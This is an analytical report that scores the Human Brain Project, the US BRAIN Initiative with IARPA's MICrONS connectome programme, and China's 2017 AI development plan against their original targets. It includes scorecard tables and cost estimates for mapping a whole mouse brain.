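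The shortfall partly excuses the project, because Markram had written in 2012 that his goal depended on sufficient funding. But another €400 million would probably not have produced a simulated human brain by 2023, because much of the necessary data did not exist.

### What the project delivered

EBRAINS is a website and a network of computing centres through which researchers can find brain data, run simulations and use about 160 software tools. When the project ended, it had 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions, and by mid-2024 it had more than 10,000 users. Pipa and colleagues warn that these counts do not distinguish people who logged in only once, and that nobody knows exactly how many users came from outside the consortium. The consortium had 155 member institutions, so at least 1,300 of the user institutions must have been outside it. Regular use was lower, with about 1,500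 people a month consulting the human brain atlas in 2024.

The platform was popular, but the organisation's chair admitted in its annual report (EBRAINS, 2023) that the finances after the project ended were "not yet assured". The Commission then granted €38 million for further development until 2026.

To make the atlas, researchers cut donated brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and used the images to map the borders between types of tissue. Because they used several brains, they could show how the position of each area varies between people. The atlas has more than 200 such maps, linked to data on nerve fibres, chemical receptors and function. One component, BigBrain, is a nearly cell-level reconstruction of a single brain. It came out in June 2013, a few months before the project began.

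The two neuromorphic machines were also older than the project. SpiNNaker, from Manchester, uses ordinary processors of the type found in mobile phones, which exchange spikes, and it runs at the speed of a living brain. By 2020 it had a million processor cores, which made it the largest neuromorphic machine built until then, according to CORDIS. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, imitates neurons with analogue circuits that run about 10,000 times faster than real ones, so it can compress hours of learning into a second or less. The project paid for the software that gave outside users access to both machines, and it supported a second generation of each. A company in Dresden now sells SpiNNaker2.

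The most promising medical result is a computer model of an individual patient's epilepsy. Some patients do not respond to drugs, but surgeons can help them by removing the tissue where seizures start, if they can find it. The researchers use the patient's brain scans to build a network of connected regions, and give each region equations that can generate a seizure. They adjust the model until it reproduces recordings from electrodes in the patient's brain, and the fitted model indicates which regions start the seizures. A French trial called EPINOV, planned for 356 patients at 13 hospitals, is testing whether using the model improves the results of surgery. In July 2024, Pipa and colleagues expected the trial's results within months.

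The epilepsy model runs on The Virtual Brain, software that simulates a whole human brain, but very coarsely. It represents each region as one average population of neurons, with no individual cells. Pipa and colleagues judged that such models could not yet represent meaningful functions such as cognition. They also wrote that large cell-level simulations were still out of reach for most researchers.

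The project also produced more than 3,000 publications, 12 granted patents and 12 start-up companies. One start-up is developing a visual implant for blind people, and another sells spinal stimulation for people with paralysis.

### How the 2024 assessment measured success

The Commission published its assessment on 19 September 2024. It had appointed five experts, four from universities and one from a neurotechnology company, all of whom had taken part in earlier reviews of the project. They worked mainly from the project's own reports and the Commission's reviews, and interviewed people inside the consortium. The three interviewees they name include Katrin Amunts, who led work on the atlas, and Steve Furber, who designed SpiNNaker. This was a sensible way to establish what the project had done, but it was poorly suited to learning what critics thought of it.

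Pipa and colleagues took the project's "specific objective" to be an infrastructure that would help neuroscientists collect, share and model data. The project produced that infrastructure, EBRAINS, so it succeeded by that definition. They also quote the 2013 aim of emulating the brain's computational capabilities, but do not assess whether the project met it.

They also report that the project exceeded 9 of the 15 key performance indicators it had set for itself. They mention in particular the numbers of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed data and models to it. They neither name the other six indicators nor give their results. The project may still have met some or all of those six targets, since reaching exactly 100% of a target would not count as exceeding it. Without the list, readers cannot tell how many targets the project missed, by how much, or how important they were.

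The organisation that runs EBRAINS kept a separate scorecard, also with 15 objectives. By the end of March 2023, with nine months left, it had achieved 3 of the objectives and 11 of the 27 results it was tracking. Its directors had cut the number of results and reworded some targets in November 2022.

Pipa and colleagues were much more critical in their detailed chapters than in their summary. They found the early research on cognition rarely went beyond what was already known and led to no major breakthroughs. They called the work on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented, without a clear coherence", and wrote that few of its products had reached EBRAINS. They also thought the project had only partly connected its robots to its brain models, and that few people used its first platform for sharing hospital data. These criticisms deserve a lot of weight because the project's funder chose the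 panel, which was otherwise well disposed towards the project.

The press mostly judged the project by the simulation. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* reported that the project "did not manage to build an entire human brain in silico" (on a computer) but had reached other goals. Economists writing in The Conversation, in an article reprinted by Medical Xpress (2023), considered it an open question whether the project had achieved its goals, although their research found that its online forum had encouraged collaboration.

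The journalists and the panel largely agree on the facts but disagree about which promise the project should be judged against. Pipa and colleagues never claim that anyone simulated a complete brain in detail, and they say plainly that science still does not fully understand the human brain.

### Sound management or a hidden miss?

There is a strong case for the change of goal. An independent committee had asked for objectives that the project could reach, and the data needed for a detailed simulation of the human brain were missing. Spending the remaining years on that simulation would have wasted most of the money. Critics such as Mainen and Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist on the mediation committee, fully supported the work on data and software tools. Infrastructure was also an original goal, and it came before emulation in the 2013 proposal. The Human Brain Project changed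 course in response to a published report, whereas DARPA quietly dropped its vehicle milestones in 1987.

However, the promised simulation had helped the project win the competition. The project later dropped this promise, its most striking one, and the four losing finalists might have used the money to deliver what they had proposed. The evaluators also explained the change inconsistently. In one chapter, they credit better communication with "realigning the public perception with its original transformative goals", which implies that the public had misunderstood those goals. But in their conclusions, they praise the project because it "rapidly redefined its objectives", which means that the goals themselves had changed.

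A programme can change a goal for good reasons and still report that it did not reach the original one. The genome project's leaders did this with their training target in 1993. The Commission could have asked its experts to add a paragraph assessing progress towards the 2013 aim as well as the current one. The consortium managed its science better after 2015, but the official record makes it too easy to overlook the original aim it gave up.

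### Scorecard

The first table scores the project against the promises of 2012 and 2013, and the second against the agreement for its final phase. The ratios count from 1 October 2013 in the first table and from April 2020 in the second. The emulation goal has two rows because "ultimately" sets no date, but a lenient reader could take the ten-year term as the deadline. It is unclear whether today's AI systems, which match human performance on many tasks, have met this goal, because the proposal does not specify which capabilities are required or how to measure them.

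| Source | Threshold | Due date | Outcome | Delay | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markram, 2012 chart | Whole human brain, detailed cells | 31 Dec 2023 | Replaced, by 2020 | – | – |
| CORDIS, first grant | First versions of six platforms | 30 Sept 2016 | Met on time, March 2016 | 6 months early | 0.83 |
| Pipa and colleagues, quoting the 2013 proposal | Integrated infrastructure for brain research | 30 Sept 2023 | Met on time | None | At most 1.0 |
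| Same | Emulating the brain's computational capabilities | None | Unscorable | – | – |
| Same, with the project's end as the deadline | Same | 30 Sept 2023 | Replaced, by 2020 | – | – |

| Source | Threshold | Due date | Outcome | Delay | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORDIS, final phase | EBRAINS established | 30 Sept 2023 | Met on time | None | At most 1.0 |
| Same | Multilevel atlas of the human brain | 30 Sept 2023 | Met on time | None | At most 1.0 |
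| Same | Five other objectives, such as "increase capacity" for modelling | 30 Sept 2023 | Unscorable; no threshold | – | – |
| Pipa and colleagues | 15 performance indicators | 30 Sept 2023 | 9 exceeded; 6 unscorable | – | – |

The infrastructure has the same grade in both tables because it was a goal throughout. The scores differ because the second table omits the simulated or emulated brain, and most of the objectives that replaced it have no threshold for success, so the project could hardly have missed them.

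## The US BRAIN Initiative and the MICrONS brain-mapping program

President Barack Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, six months before the Human Brain Project began. Its planners promised tools and maps rather than a simulated brain. The NIH BRAIN Initiative, the part of the National Institutes of Health that runs most of the work, describes the project as a ten-year effort to speed up the development and use of tools for understanding the brain.

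MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) was smaller than the BRAIN Initiative but had a bolder goal. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, wanted to map a cubic millimetre of mouse brain and use the findings to make computers learn as people do. The scientists produced something very close to the planned map, but their learning programs did not reach human level.

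### The BRAIN 2025 plan

A working group co-chaired by the neurobiologist Cori Bargmann wrote the initiative's plan, *BRAIN 2025*, which an NIH advisory committee approved on 5 June 2014. Live Science's *Ambitious Brain-Mapping Project's Science Goals Revealed* reports that Bargmann told the committee scientists had studied neurons one at a time for 60 years and imaged whole brains for 20, but that most cognition happens "somewhere in between". The group therefore concentrated on groups of connected neurons, called circuits.

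The plan has seven priority areas, listed in the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Priority Areas*. The first three are a census of the brain's cell types, circuit maps at every scale from single synapses to the whole brain, and recordings of many neurons at once. The others cover experiments that switch neurons on and off, theory, research on human brains, and combining all of these. The first five years were for building the technology and the next five for using it.

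The working group asked for $400 million a year in the first stage and $500 million a year in the second, up to 2025, or $4.5 billion in total, according to Fierce Healthcare's *NIH working group urges $4.5 billion budget for BRAIN Initiative*. The planners were less precise about results. Their goal of "circuit maps at every scale" sets no minimum size or accuracy, so it is nearly as hard to fail as the Human Brain Project's later aim to "increase capacity" for modelling.

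### What the initiative had delivered by 2026

The census is the clearest success. Researchers separate brain tissue into single cells, measure which genes each cell is using, and group cells with similar patterns into types. In December 2023 Zizhen Yao and colleagues at the Allen Institute published an atlas of the whole mouse brain that sorts about 4 million cells into some 5,300 types. It soon became a standard reference, and the Allen Institute's *About this Challenge* describes a 2025 contest that scored computer programs by how well they matched new data to it. Another team published a first draft of a human brain atlas in October 2023, with over 3,000 types from three donors. The planners also wanted to explain what each type does, which a list of types does not do.

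Complete wiring maps, called connectomes, exist only for small animals. In 2024, a team led from Princeton published the first connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain. It has around 130 million synapses in 0.0175 cubic millimetres of wiring, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *5 amazing visuals*. Google made that map with the Janelia research campus and other partners. The largest mammalian map that combines wiring with recorded activity comes from MICrONS, which NIH helped to fund.

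The BRAIN Initiative's funding grew and then shrank. NIH had spent $2.4 billion on brain-cell and related projects and expected to reach $5 billion by 2026, according to *What's next for the Human Genome Project*, a news report reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project. The New York Times (2025) reported that Congress then cut the initiative's budget by 40% in 2024, and that a bill President Trump signed in March 2025 cut it by another 20%. Together, the cuts left the initiative with 48% of its earlier budget. In August 2026 NIH invited proposals for a new circuits programme and gave scientists 38 days to apply, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). The atlases and the MICrONS data came out before the cuts, so the cuts mainly affect later work.

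### How MICrONS worked

IARPA invited proposals on 8 January 2015 for a five-year programme in three phases. In each phase, the teams would study a mammal's cortex, write learning algorithms based on what they found, and take a test. The first test covered judging similarity, the second classifying new examples, and the third recognising things despite changes in their appearance. The teams would use the results of each phase to improve the algorithms in the next, and the final algorithms would "achieve human-like performance", according to IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) Program* (2015).

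Three teams started work on MICrONS in 2016 with a budget of $100 million, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute and Princeton University together produced the cubic-millimetre map from a single mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how they made it.

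1. At Baylor, the mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched film clips and moving patterns. Its neurons carried a protein that glows when a cell is active, and a laser microscope filmed them to a depth of half a millimetre. Fourteen sessions gave recordings from an estimated 75,909 neurons.
2. The Allen Institute cut the same piece of brain into 27,972 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine in shifts, day and night, for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row would have broken the trail of the nerve fibres.
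3. Five electron microscopes photographed 26,652 of the slices in about six months, producing 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of images.
4. At Princeton, neural networks lined up the images, traced each cell from slice to slice and marked the synapses.
5. People corrected the tracing, a job called proofreading. By September 2024 the map included more than a million corrections.
6. The team used blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks to match the neurons filmed in the living mouse with the same neurons in the electron microscope images.

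The published map has more than 200,000 cells, including 84,035 individually separated neurons, and 524 million synapses. A check against 8,611 hand-marked synapses suggests that the software found 89% of the real synapses and that 96% of those it marked were real. In 1979, Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, used a request for almost exactly this map as his example of asking for the impossible.

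### Scoring the map

IARPA repeated the announcement's thresholds when it answered bidders' questions. By the end of Phase 2, the tissue images had to cover at least one cubic millimetre and span the full thickness of the cortex. The recordings had to cover at least 1,000 by 1,000 by 500 micrometres, and the recorded region had to lie entirely within the imaged one. The teams also had to reconstruct the shapes of all the neurons.

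The reconstructed block measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres in the living brain, or 0.93 cubic millimetres, which is 7% short of one cubic millimetre. But the team photographed more tissue than it reconstructed. It chose a run of about 20,000 slices with no two consecutive ones missing, and if the remaining slices were the same size, the images cover about 1.2 cubic millimetres. The threshold applied to the images collected, so the team probably met it. The filmed region was also large enough, at 1.2 by 1.1 by 0.5 millimetres, but it could not fit inside a block only 0.87 millimetres wide, which is probably one reason the team could confidently match only about 29,600 of the filmed neurons.

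The requirement to reconstruct every neuron is the hardest to grade. The software traced most dendrites, the branches that receive signals, accurately. It was much less accurate with axons, the thin output fibres, and people had proofread the axons of only 1,433 neurons, or 1.7% of the total, when the paper came out. So for most synapses, the map reliably shows which cell receives the signal but often not which cell sends it. The map is not a finished wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre, but neuroscientists can already do a lot with the corrected part. For example, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* presents evidence that neurons with similar responses prefer to connect to each other.

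The teams released the data in July 2021, about five years after they started. The imaging was a Phase 2 milestone, due before the end of the programme, so judging it against the programme's end date favours IARPA.

### Scoring the machine-learning goal

Sandia National Laboratories evaluated the algorithms. According to Sandia Lab News (2016), an algorithm would be given one example of a kind of object and have to pick out the others from thousands of images, which people would sort first to confirm the right answers. In the last phase, each team would also have to show that its algorithm worked on data unlike anything a person senses. IARPA (2015) gave weather-balloon measurements and share prices as examples.

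*MICrONS* (2022), IARPA's closing fact sheet, reports that a "neurally informed algorithm" outperformed the state of the art in mid-2019, as a proof of concept. The final algorithms were more robust to noise when analysing difficult visual scenes. IARPA did not claim human-like performance, and the sheet still describes machine learning as unable to rival people. It also gives no result for the test on non-sensory data.

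*Learning from brains how to regularize machines*, a 2019 paper by Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and colleagues, describes how mouse brain activity was used to improve an image classifier without a wiring map. The cubic-millimetre wiring data was not yet available. The researchers showed pictures to mice, measured which pairs of pictures produced similar responses, and trained the classifier to treat the same pairs as similar. The classifier then coped better with noisy images.

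There is little sign that the wiring data has changed AI methods since. AI has more clearly helped neuroscience. Neural networks traced the cells in the MICrONS images, and *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that a network trained on the mouse's responses to videos can predict how the mouse's neurons respond to new kinds of stimulus. Meanwhile, AI companies improved their systems' ability to learn from few examples by training much larger networks on much more data. OpenAI's CLIP, released in January 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures and could then sort images into categories it knew only by name. Current systems match people on many tasks of this kind.

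By design, the programme's learning goal depended on the map, which was ready only at the end. Even an earlier map might not have been enough, because a wiring diagram alone does not determine how neurons behave, as Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) note in *Connectomes*. IARPA gave the scientists five years to get from such a diagram to a learning rule, with no established method. The map may still influence AI later, as earlier findings about the visual cortex did, but IARPA had forecast a result within the programme.

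### Would a whole mouse brain follow the same schedule?

One explanation for the success of maps is that the effort scales predictably with volume. Scientists can measure how much work one block takes and multiply by the number of blocks to get a schedule, but they can't do this for a learning rule that nobody has discovered yet. The next step, mapping a whole mouse brain, is a good test of this explanation. In 2019 a second BRAIN working group called a whole mouse connectome a transformative project, according to *The mind of a mouse*, a commentary that five of the group's members co-wrote. The director of the NIH BRAIN Initiative notes in *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* that a mouse brain has about 500 times the volume of the MICrONS block.

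The explanation works for imaging. MICrONS produced 2 petabytes of images, and 500 times that is 1,000 petabytes, which matches the estimate in *The mind of a mouse*. A 2023 study by the medical charity Wellcome put the figure at about 500 petabytes, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Wellcome expected imaging to cost $200 million to $300 million and to take 20 microscopes five years. At the MICrONS pace, finishing in that time would take 250 microscopes, so Wellcome was counting on machines about 12 times as fast, which is an ordinary engineering target.

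Proofreading is harder to scale. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimated that it might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, and called it the most expensive step. By comparison, proofreading the male fly's nervous system took 29 experts three years, or about 44 person-years, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Kyllmann and Keesey estimated that the mouse has about 700 times as many neurons as the fly. The MICrONS team needed 100 to 1,000 corrections per axon, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. Truckenbrodt, arguing for investment in brain mapping, gave a figure of 30 hours of manual work per neuron.

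| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Person-years for a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Male fly, scaled by number of neurons | 44 × 700 | About 31,000 |
| Wellcome | Its own estimate | About 100,000 |
| MICrONS, fastest rate | 70 million neurons × 100 corrections ÷ 600 a week | At least 230,000 |
| Male fly, scaled by volume | 44 × 13,000, assuming that the nerve cord is as large as the brain | About 600,000 |
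| Truckenbrodt | 70 million neurons × 30 hours | About 1 million |

The highest figure is more than 30 times the lowest. None of them is a careful forecast, and the MICrONS one is probably too high for the many small, simple cells in the mouse's cerebellum. But the two fly figures use the same measured labour and still differ almost twentyfold, because one is scaled by number of neurons and the other by volume. Errors depend on how thin and long the axons are and how many slices have defects, and volume is a poor guide to any of these.

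Wellcome estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Even the low end exceeds the $4.5 billion that planners in 2014 wanted for the entire BRAIN Initiative. The low end agrees with recent work on zebrafish larvae, which cost roughly $100 per neuron according to *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, since 70 million mouse neurons at that price come to $7 billion. E11 Bio (2024), which is developing a method that labels neurons to make them easier to trace, says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost, but its own figures give about 86% to 95%.

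Wellcome recommended a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, or by 2033 to 2038, although it estimated that the work could take up to 17 years, or until 2040. Current grants fund much less than that. NINDS, an NIH institute, announced that NIH had funded 11 projects in a follow-on programme called BRAIN CONNECTS. The Harvard centre for mouse connectomics received $3.3 million in 2024 for a project that runs to August 2028 (NIH RePORTER, *A Center for High-throughput Integrative Mouse Connectomics*, 2024). The Allen Institute aims to map 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of the mouse brain (*Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque*). Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for the 2024 fly map, has decided against another "Mount Everest" project and will use $19 million to make smaller maps for other researchers (The Transmitter, *Inside a $19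 million effort to expand connectome technology*, 2026).

Better software could change these numbers quickly. One program made over 164,000 of the corrections to the MICrONS map by itself, and *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate when further corrections stop making much difference. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so the estimate of 100,000 person-years is probably already too high for a project starting today. The date for the mouse brain therefore depends mainly on progress in AI, which is much harder to predict than the microscope work. 2038 looks too early unless proofreading labour falls sharply and the project gets far more money.

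### Scorecard

The cell census ratio uses a start date of June 2014, when NIH's committee approved the plan. The MICrONS ratios use the start of 2016, the earliest the teams could have begun, so they are upper limits. There is no published number for "human-like", so that row uses IARPA's own account of the gap as evidence.

| Source | Threshold | Due date | Outcome | Delay | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
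| BRAIN 2025 plan | Census of cell types, whole mouse brain | 30 Sept 2025 | Met on time, Dec 2023 | 1.8 years early | 0.84 |
| Same | Circuit maps from synapses to the whole brain | 30 Sept 2025 | Unscorable; no size or accuracy | – | – |
| Same | Recording many neurons at once | 30 Sept 2025 | Unscorable; no number | – | – |
| IARPA | Images of 1 cubic millimetre of cortex | Early to late 2021 | Met on time or slightly late, by July 2021, if all the slices count | Up to 7 months | Up to 1.1 |
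| Same | Activity recorded in 1,000 × 1,000 × 500 micrometres | Early to late 2021 | Met on time or slightly late on size; not wholly inside the reconstructed block | Up to 7 months | Up to 1.1 |
| Same | Shapes of all neurons, with corrected axons | Early to late 2021 | Missed; 1,433 of 84,035 by 2025 | Over 4 years so far | At least 1.8 |
| Same | Human-like learning from brain-derived algorithms | Early to late 2021 | Missed; others later matched people on many such tasks without wiring data | – | – |
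| Same | Demonstration on non-sensory data | Early to late 2021 | Unscorable; no reported result | – | – |
| Wellcome | Whole mouse brain connectome | 31 Dec 2038 | Not yet due | – | – |

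## China's 2017 AI plan and its targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The programmes in Japan, the United States and Europe had promised machines, maps and simulations. The Chinese planners promised scientific leadership and an industry of a certain size, with targets in yuan for 2020, 2025 and 2030. According to an institute under a Chinese government ministry, the industry passed the 2030 target in 2025, but in 2026 Chinese statisticians were still working out what the AI industry includes.

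### The three steps

The wording here follows DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the work of four specialists in Chinese affairs.

| Due | Core AI industry | Related industries | State of the art |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | "In step with globally advanced levels" |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading |
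| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | Theory, technology and applications world-leading |

The planners called these "strategic objectives", so they are targets rather than forecasts. To meet them, the core industry had to grow by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year from then to 2030. The objectives also cover technical standards, ethical norms and laws. They do not define "core" or "related" industries.

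The planners wrote that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, but that it already led the world in voice and visual recognition.

### The official totals

The most widely quoted totals come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to the state news agency Xinhua, CAICT put the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, about twice the target of 150 billion and up 15.1% from 2019. That growth rate implies about 263 billion yuan in 2019, so by this count the industry passed the target at least a year early.

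In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said that China's core AI industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025*, 2026). This is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 target.

CAICT seems to have counted the same things in its 2024 and 2025 totals. TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) splits the 2024 total into 309.9 billion yuan for infrastructure, 31.5 billion for models and software frameworks, and 566.5 billion for applications. In 2025 these parts grew by 59%, 189% and 22%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). Applying those rates gives about 1.27 trillion yuan, 40% more than in 2024, which matches the overall growth CAICT announced.

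### Who decides what counts

Earlier figures are harder to reconcile. A June 2024 report put the core industry at 578.4 billion yuan in 2023, up 13.9%, according to Yan (2024), in *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023*. CAICT's total for 2024 was over 900 billion, up 24%, which implies about 730 billion for 2023. Comparing the two published totals would give growth of at least 56% in 2024, compared with the 24% CAICT reported.

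Official totals for 2024 also differ. The China Internet Network Information Center put the AI industry at over 700 billion yuan, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025). In Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025), the city claimed nearly 350 billion yuan and half the national total. This also implies a national total of about 700 billion, whereas 350 billion is only 39% of CAICT's figure.

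According to industry ministry figures reported by Global Times, the sector grew by 700% between 2019 and 2022. Had it grown that much from CAICT's 263 billion yuan, it would have been worth 2.1 trillion in 2022, far more than CAICT counted three years later. The ministry must have started from a much lower figure. It may have used the 2019 estimate of just over 51 billion yuan in *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* (2020), a report by the Chinese consultancy iiMedia Research.

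These discrepancies may have arisen because different bodies counted different things, and they do not show that anyone stretched the definition to hit a target. But the State Council set the targets without a definition, and CAICT, an institute under one of its ministries, later chose what to count. CAICT has since led the drafting of two industry standards, one to define the AI sector and one to identify AI companies. These may make later totals easier to check, but they came too late to settle what the 2020 and 2025 targets meant.

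The boundary of the AI industry matters because AI gets added to products that already exist. CAICT credited the growth in applications in 2024 to AI phones, computers and connected cars. If a phone maker adds an AI feature and statisticians count the phone's whole price, the measured size of the industry grows even if no more phones are sold. Experts disagree on what counts as an AI phone. The market researcher Canalys requires a phone to run generative models itself, faster than an adult reads. The Chinese think tank CCID has a looser definition, which requires efficient computing and support for AI agents but sets no minimum speed.

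Zhu, Geng and He (2026), in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, describe an attempt to measure the industry better. Geng works at the research institute of China's National Bureau of Statistics. They list the official industry codes that count as core AI, then use 110 keywords to find other companies, which government departments confirm one by one. The method is open to inspection, but the list, drawn up for Zhejiang province, is very broad and includes computer manufacturing, animation and game content, and 3D-printing equipment. The keywords include "database" and "blockchain". In one region where they applied the method, the industry's revenue rose by 11.6% in 2024 and its profit fell by 2.1%. They expect to revise the scope as the technology changes.

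TechNode describes CAICT's figures as revenue, and adding up revenue also inflates the total. When a chip maker sells a chip to a server maker, which sells the server to a computing centre, the chip can be counted two or three times. Value added avoids this by subtracting what each company bought from the others. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) reports that value added in the core industries of the whole digital economy was 10.5% of GDP in 2024. The AI total can't be compared with GDP in the same way because it measures revenue.

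### Independent estimates

The Chinese market researcher iResearch defines the core industry more narrowly, as seven technologies including computer vision, speech and AI chips. Its *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022) valued the industry at 158.5 billion yuan in 2020, slightly above the target. For 2024, iResearch (2025) gave 269.7 billion yuan, up 26.2% from the previous year but less than a third of CAICT's total. Another year of the same growth would bring it to about 340 billion yuan in 2025, short of the 400 billion target.

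Without applications such as phones and cars, CAICT's total for 2025 still meets that year's target, but not yet the 2030 one. Infrastructure and models made up 45% of the total, or at least 540 billion yuan. The infrastructure figure also has a problem of scope. The journalist Gu reported that the market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur valued China's AI computing market at $19 billion in 2024. That is about 138 billion yuan, less than half of CAICT's figure for infrastructure.

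The private company iiMedia Research estimated China's AI industry at 150 billion yuan for 2020 and forecast 400 billion for 2025, and its 2020 report forecast over 1 trillion for 2030. These figures match the State Council's three targets, so the company probably copied them from the plan instead of measuring the industry. Its report *2024-2025年中国人工智能行业发展趋势研究报告* gives 747 billion yuan for 2024.

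The targets for related industries are larger, but the evidence on them is much weaker. There appears to be no official total for 2020 or 2025. iResearch, which counts the hardware, software and services that customers buy along with AI products, put the 2020 total at 568.7 billion yuan, a little over half the target. It forecast 1.74 trillion for 2025, about a third of the target. Other definitions give very different results. China Services Info's *China's AI industry achieves fruitful outcomes* (2023) cites an estimate of 24 trillion yuan by 2025 for industries related to AI computing, nearly five times the plan's figure.

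### Keeping pace, breaking through and leading

By research output, China was close behind the United States in 2020. Tsinghua University's *人工智能发展报告 2020* (2020) placed it right after the United States in more than ten fields, including language processing and machine learning, and ahead in multimedia and the internet of things. It still had to catch up in robotics, computer graphics and the theory of computation. In December 2019, the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2019) reported that Chinese speech recognition was already at the leading international level. In large language models, Chinese companies were following. iResearch dates their race to build such models from OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in mid-2020. The planners did not say how far behind a country could be and still count as "in step", so it is unclear whether China was.

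The plan set two targets for 2025. The first was for "some technologies and applications" to lead the world, which was an easy target because, by the planners' own account, China already led in voice and visual recognition in 2017. The second was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory. Chinese companies have made important advances, but no test distinguishes a major breakthrough from an ordinary one, or basic theory from good engineering. According to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), a ministry official, Wei Wei, was still promising in December 2026 to push for breakthroughs in high-end chips and underlying algorithms, both of which the 2017 planners had listed among China's weaknesses.

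Model performance is easier to compare. In 2023 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and by the end of 2024 the lead was 0.3 points. Bank of China's *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议* (2025) takes these figures from Stanford's AI Index but presents them as the gap on the main benchmarks in general. The Index's gap on HumanEval, a programming test, was larger, at 3.7 points. A small gap on an old test may mean only that both models are near the maximum score.

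By December 2026 the strongest public models came from three American companies, and the best Chinese models were some months behind. The Chinese models were the best in the world among those that anyone can download, which supports the "some technologies" part of the 2025 goal. The 2030 goal is much more ambitious. China could close a gap of some months in four years, but there is no agreed measure of the world's "primary AI innovation center", so people could name different countries on the same evidence.

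The legal goal for 2025 was the "initial establishment" of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms. In 2022, Chinese regulators issued rules for recommendation algorithms that require companies to register their algorithms, according to slides from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). Rules for generative AI followed in 2023. China has no single AI law, but "initial establishment" does not require one, so this goal was met.

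### What the plan caused

One view is that the State Council made a forecast and that local governments and companies then made it come true. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The central government signals what it wants, local governments and private investors pay for projects, and many fail while some succeed. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks this method worked for mobile internet services in the 2010s.

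Plenty of evidence shows that officials acted on the plan. It called for China to cultivate leading "backbone enterprises" by 2020, and in December of that year Guangdong province certified 13 AI companies as backbone enterprises, according to the Guangdong Department of Industry and Information Technology's *广东省工业和信息化厅关于公布2020年广东省大数据、人工智能骨干（培育）企业* (2020). Companies applied, cities recommended them and experts reviewed the list. Beijing's municipal government wrote its own three-year plan and expected to meet it a year early, according to its *Core Output Value of Beijing's AI Industry to Surpass CNY 300 Billion* (2024).

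The central government also funded research. A 2020 call for proposals under the plan, *科技创新2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, repeats the sequence of first keeping pace and then leading, but its goals are much easier to check than the plan's. One project had to build a brain-inspired network of at least a million neurons, cut the labelled data needed by a factor of ten, and publish the code.

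The other view is that private companies would have produced the growth without the plan. The planners wrote that the market should lead and that companies should choose the technology. Investment was also already rising. According to Singer, Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, but the plan came out more than halfway through 2017, so it can explain only part of that rise. The Chinese Institute of New Generation AI Development Strategies' *中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告（2024）* credits national strategy with guiding the industry, but describes platform companies as its dominant force. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, grew out of a private hedge fund.

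China's share of the world's AI companies also suggests that its AI sector was growing about as fast as the rest of the world's. CAICT put the share at 15% both in September 2025, when China had about 5,300 AI companies, and in June 2026, when it had 6,600. This is weak evidence, because the figures cover less than a year and don't account for the size of the companies.

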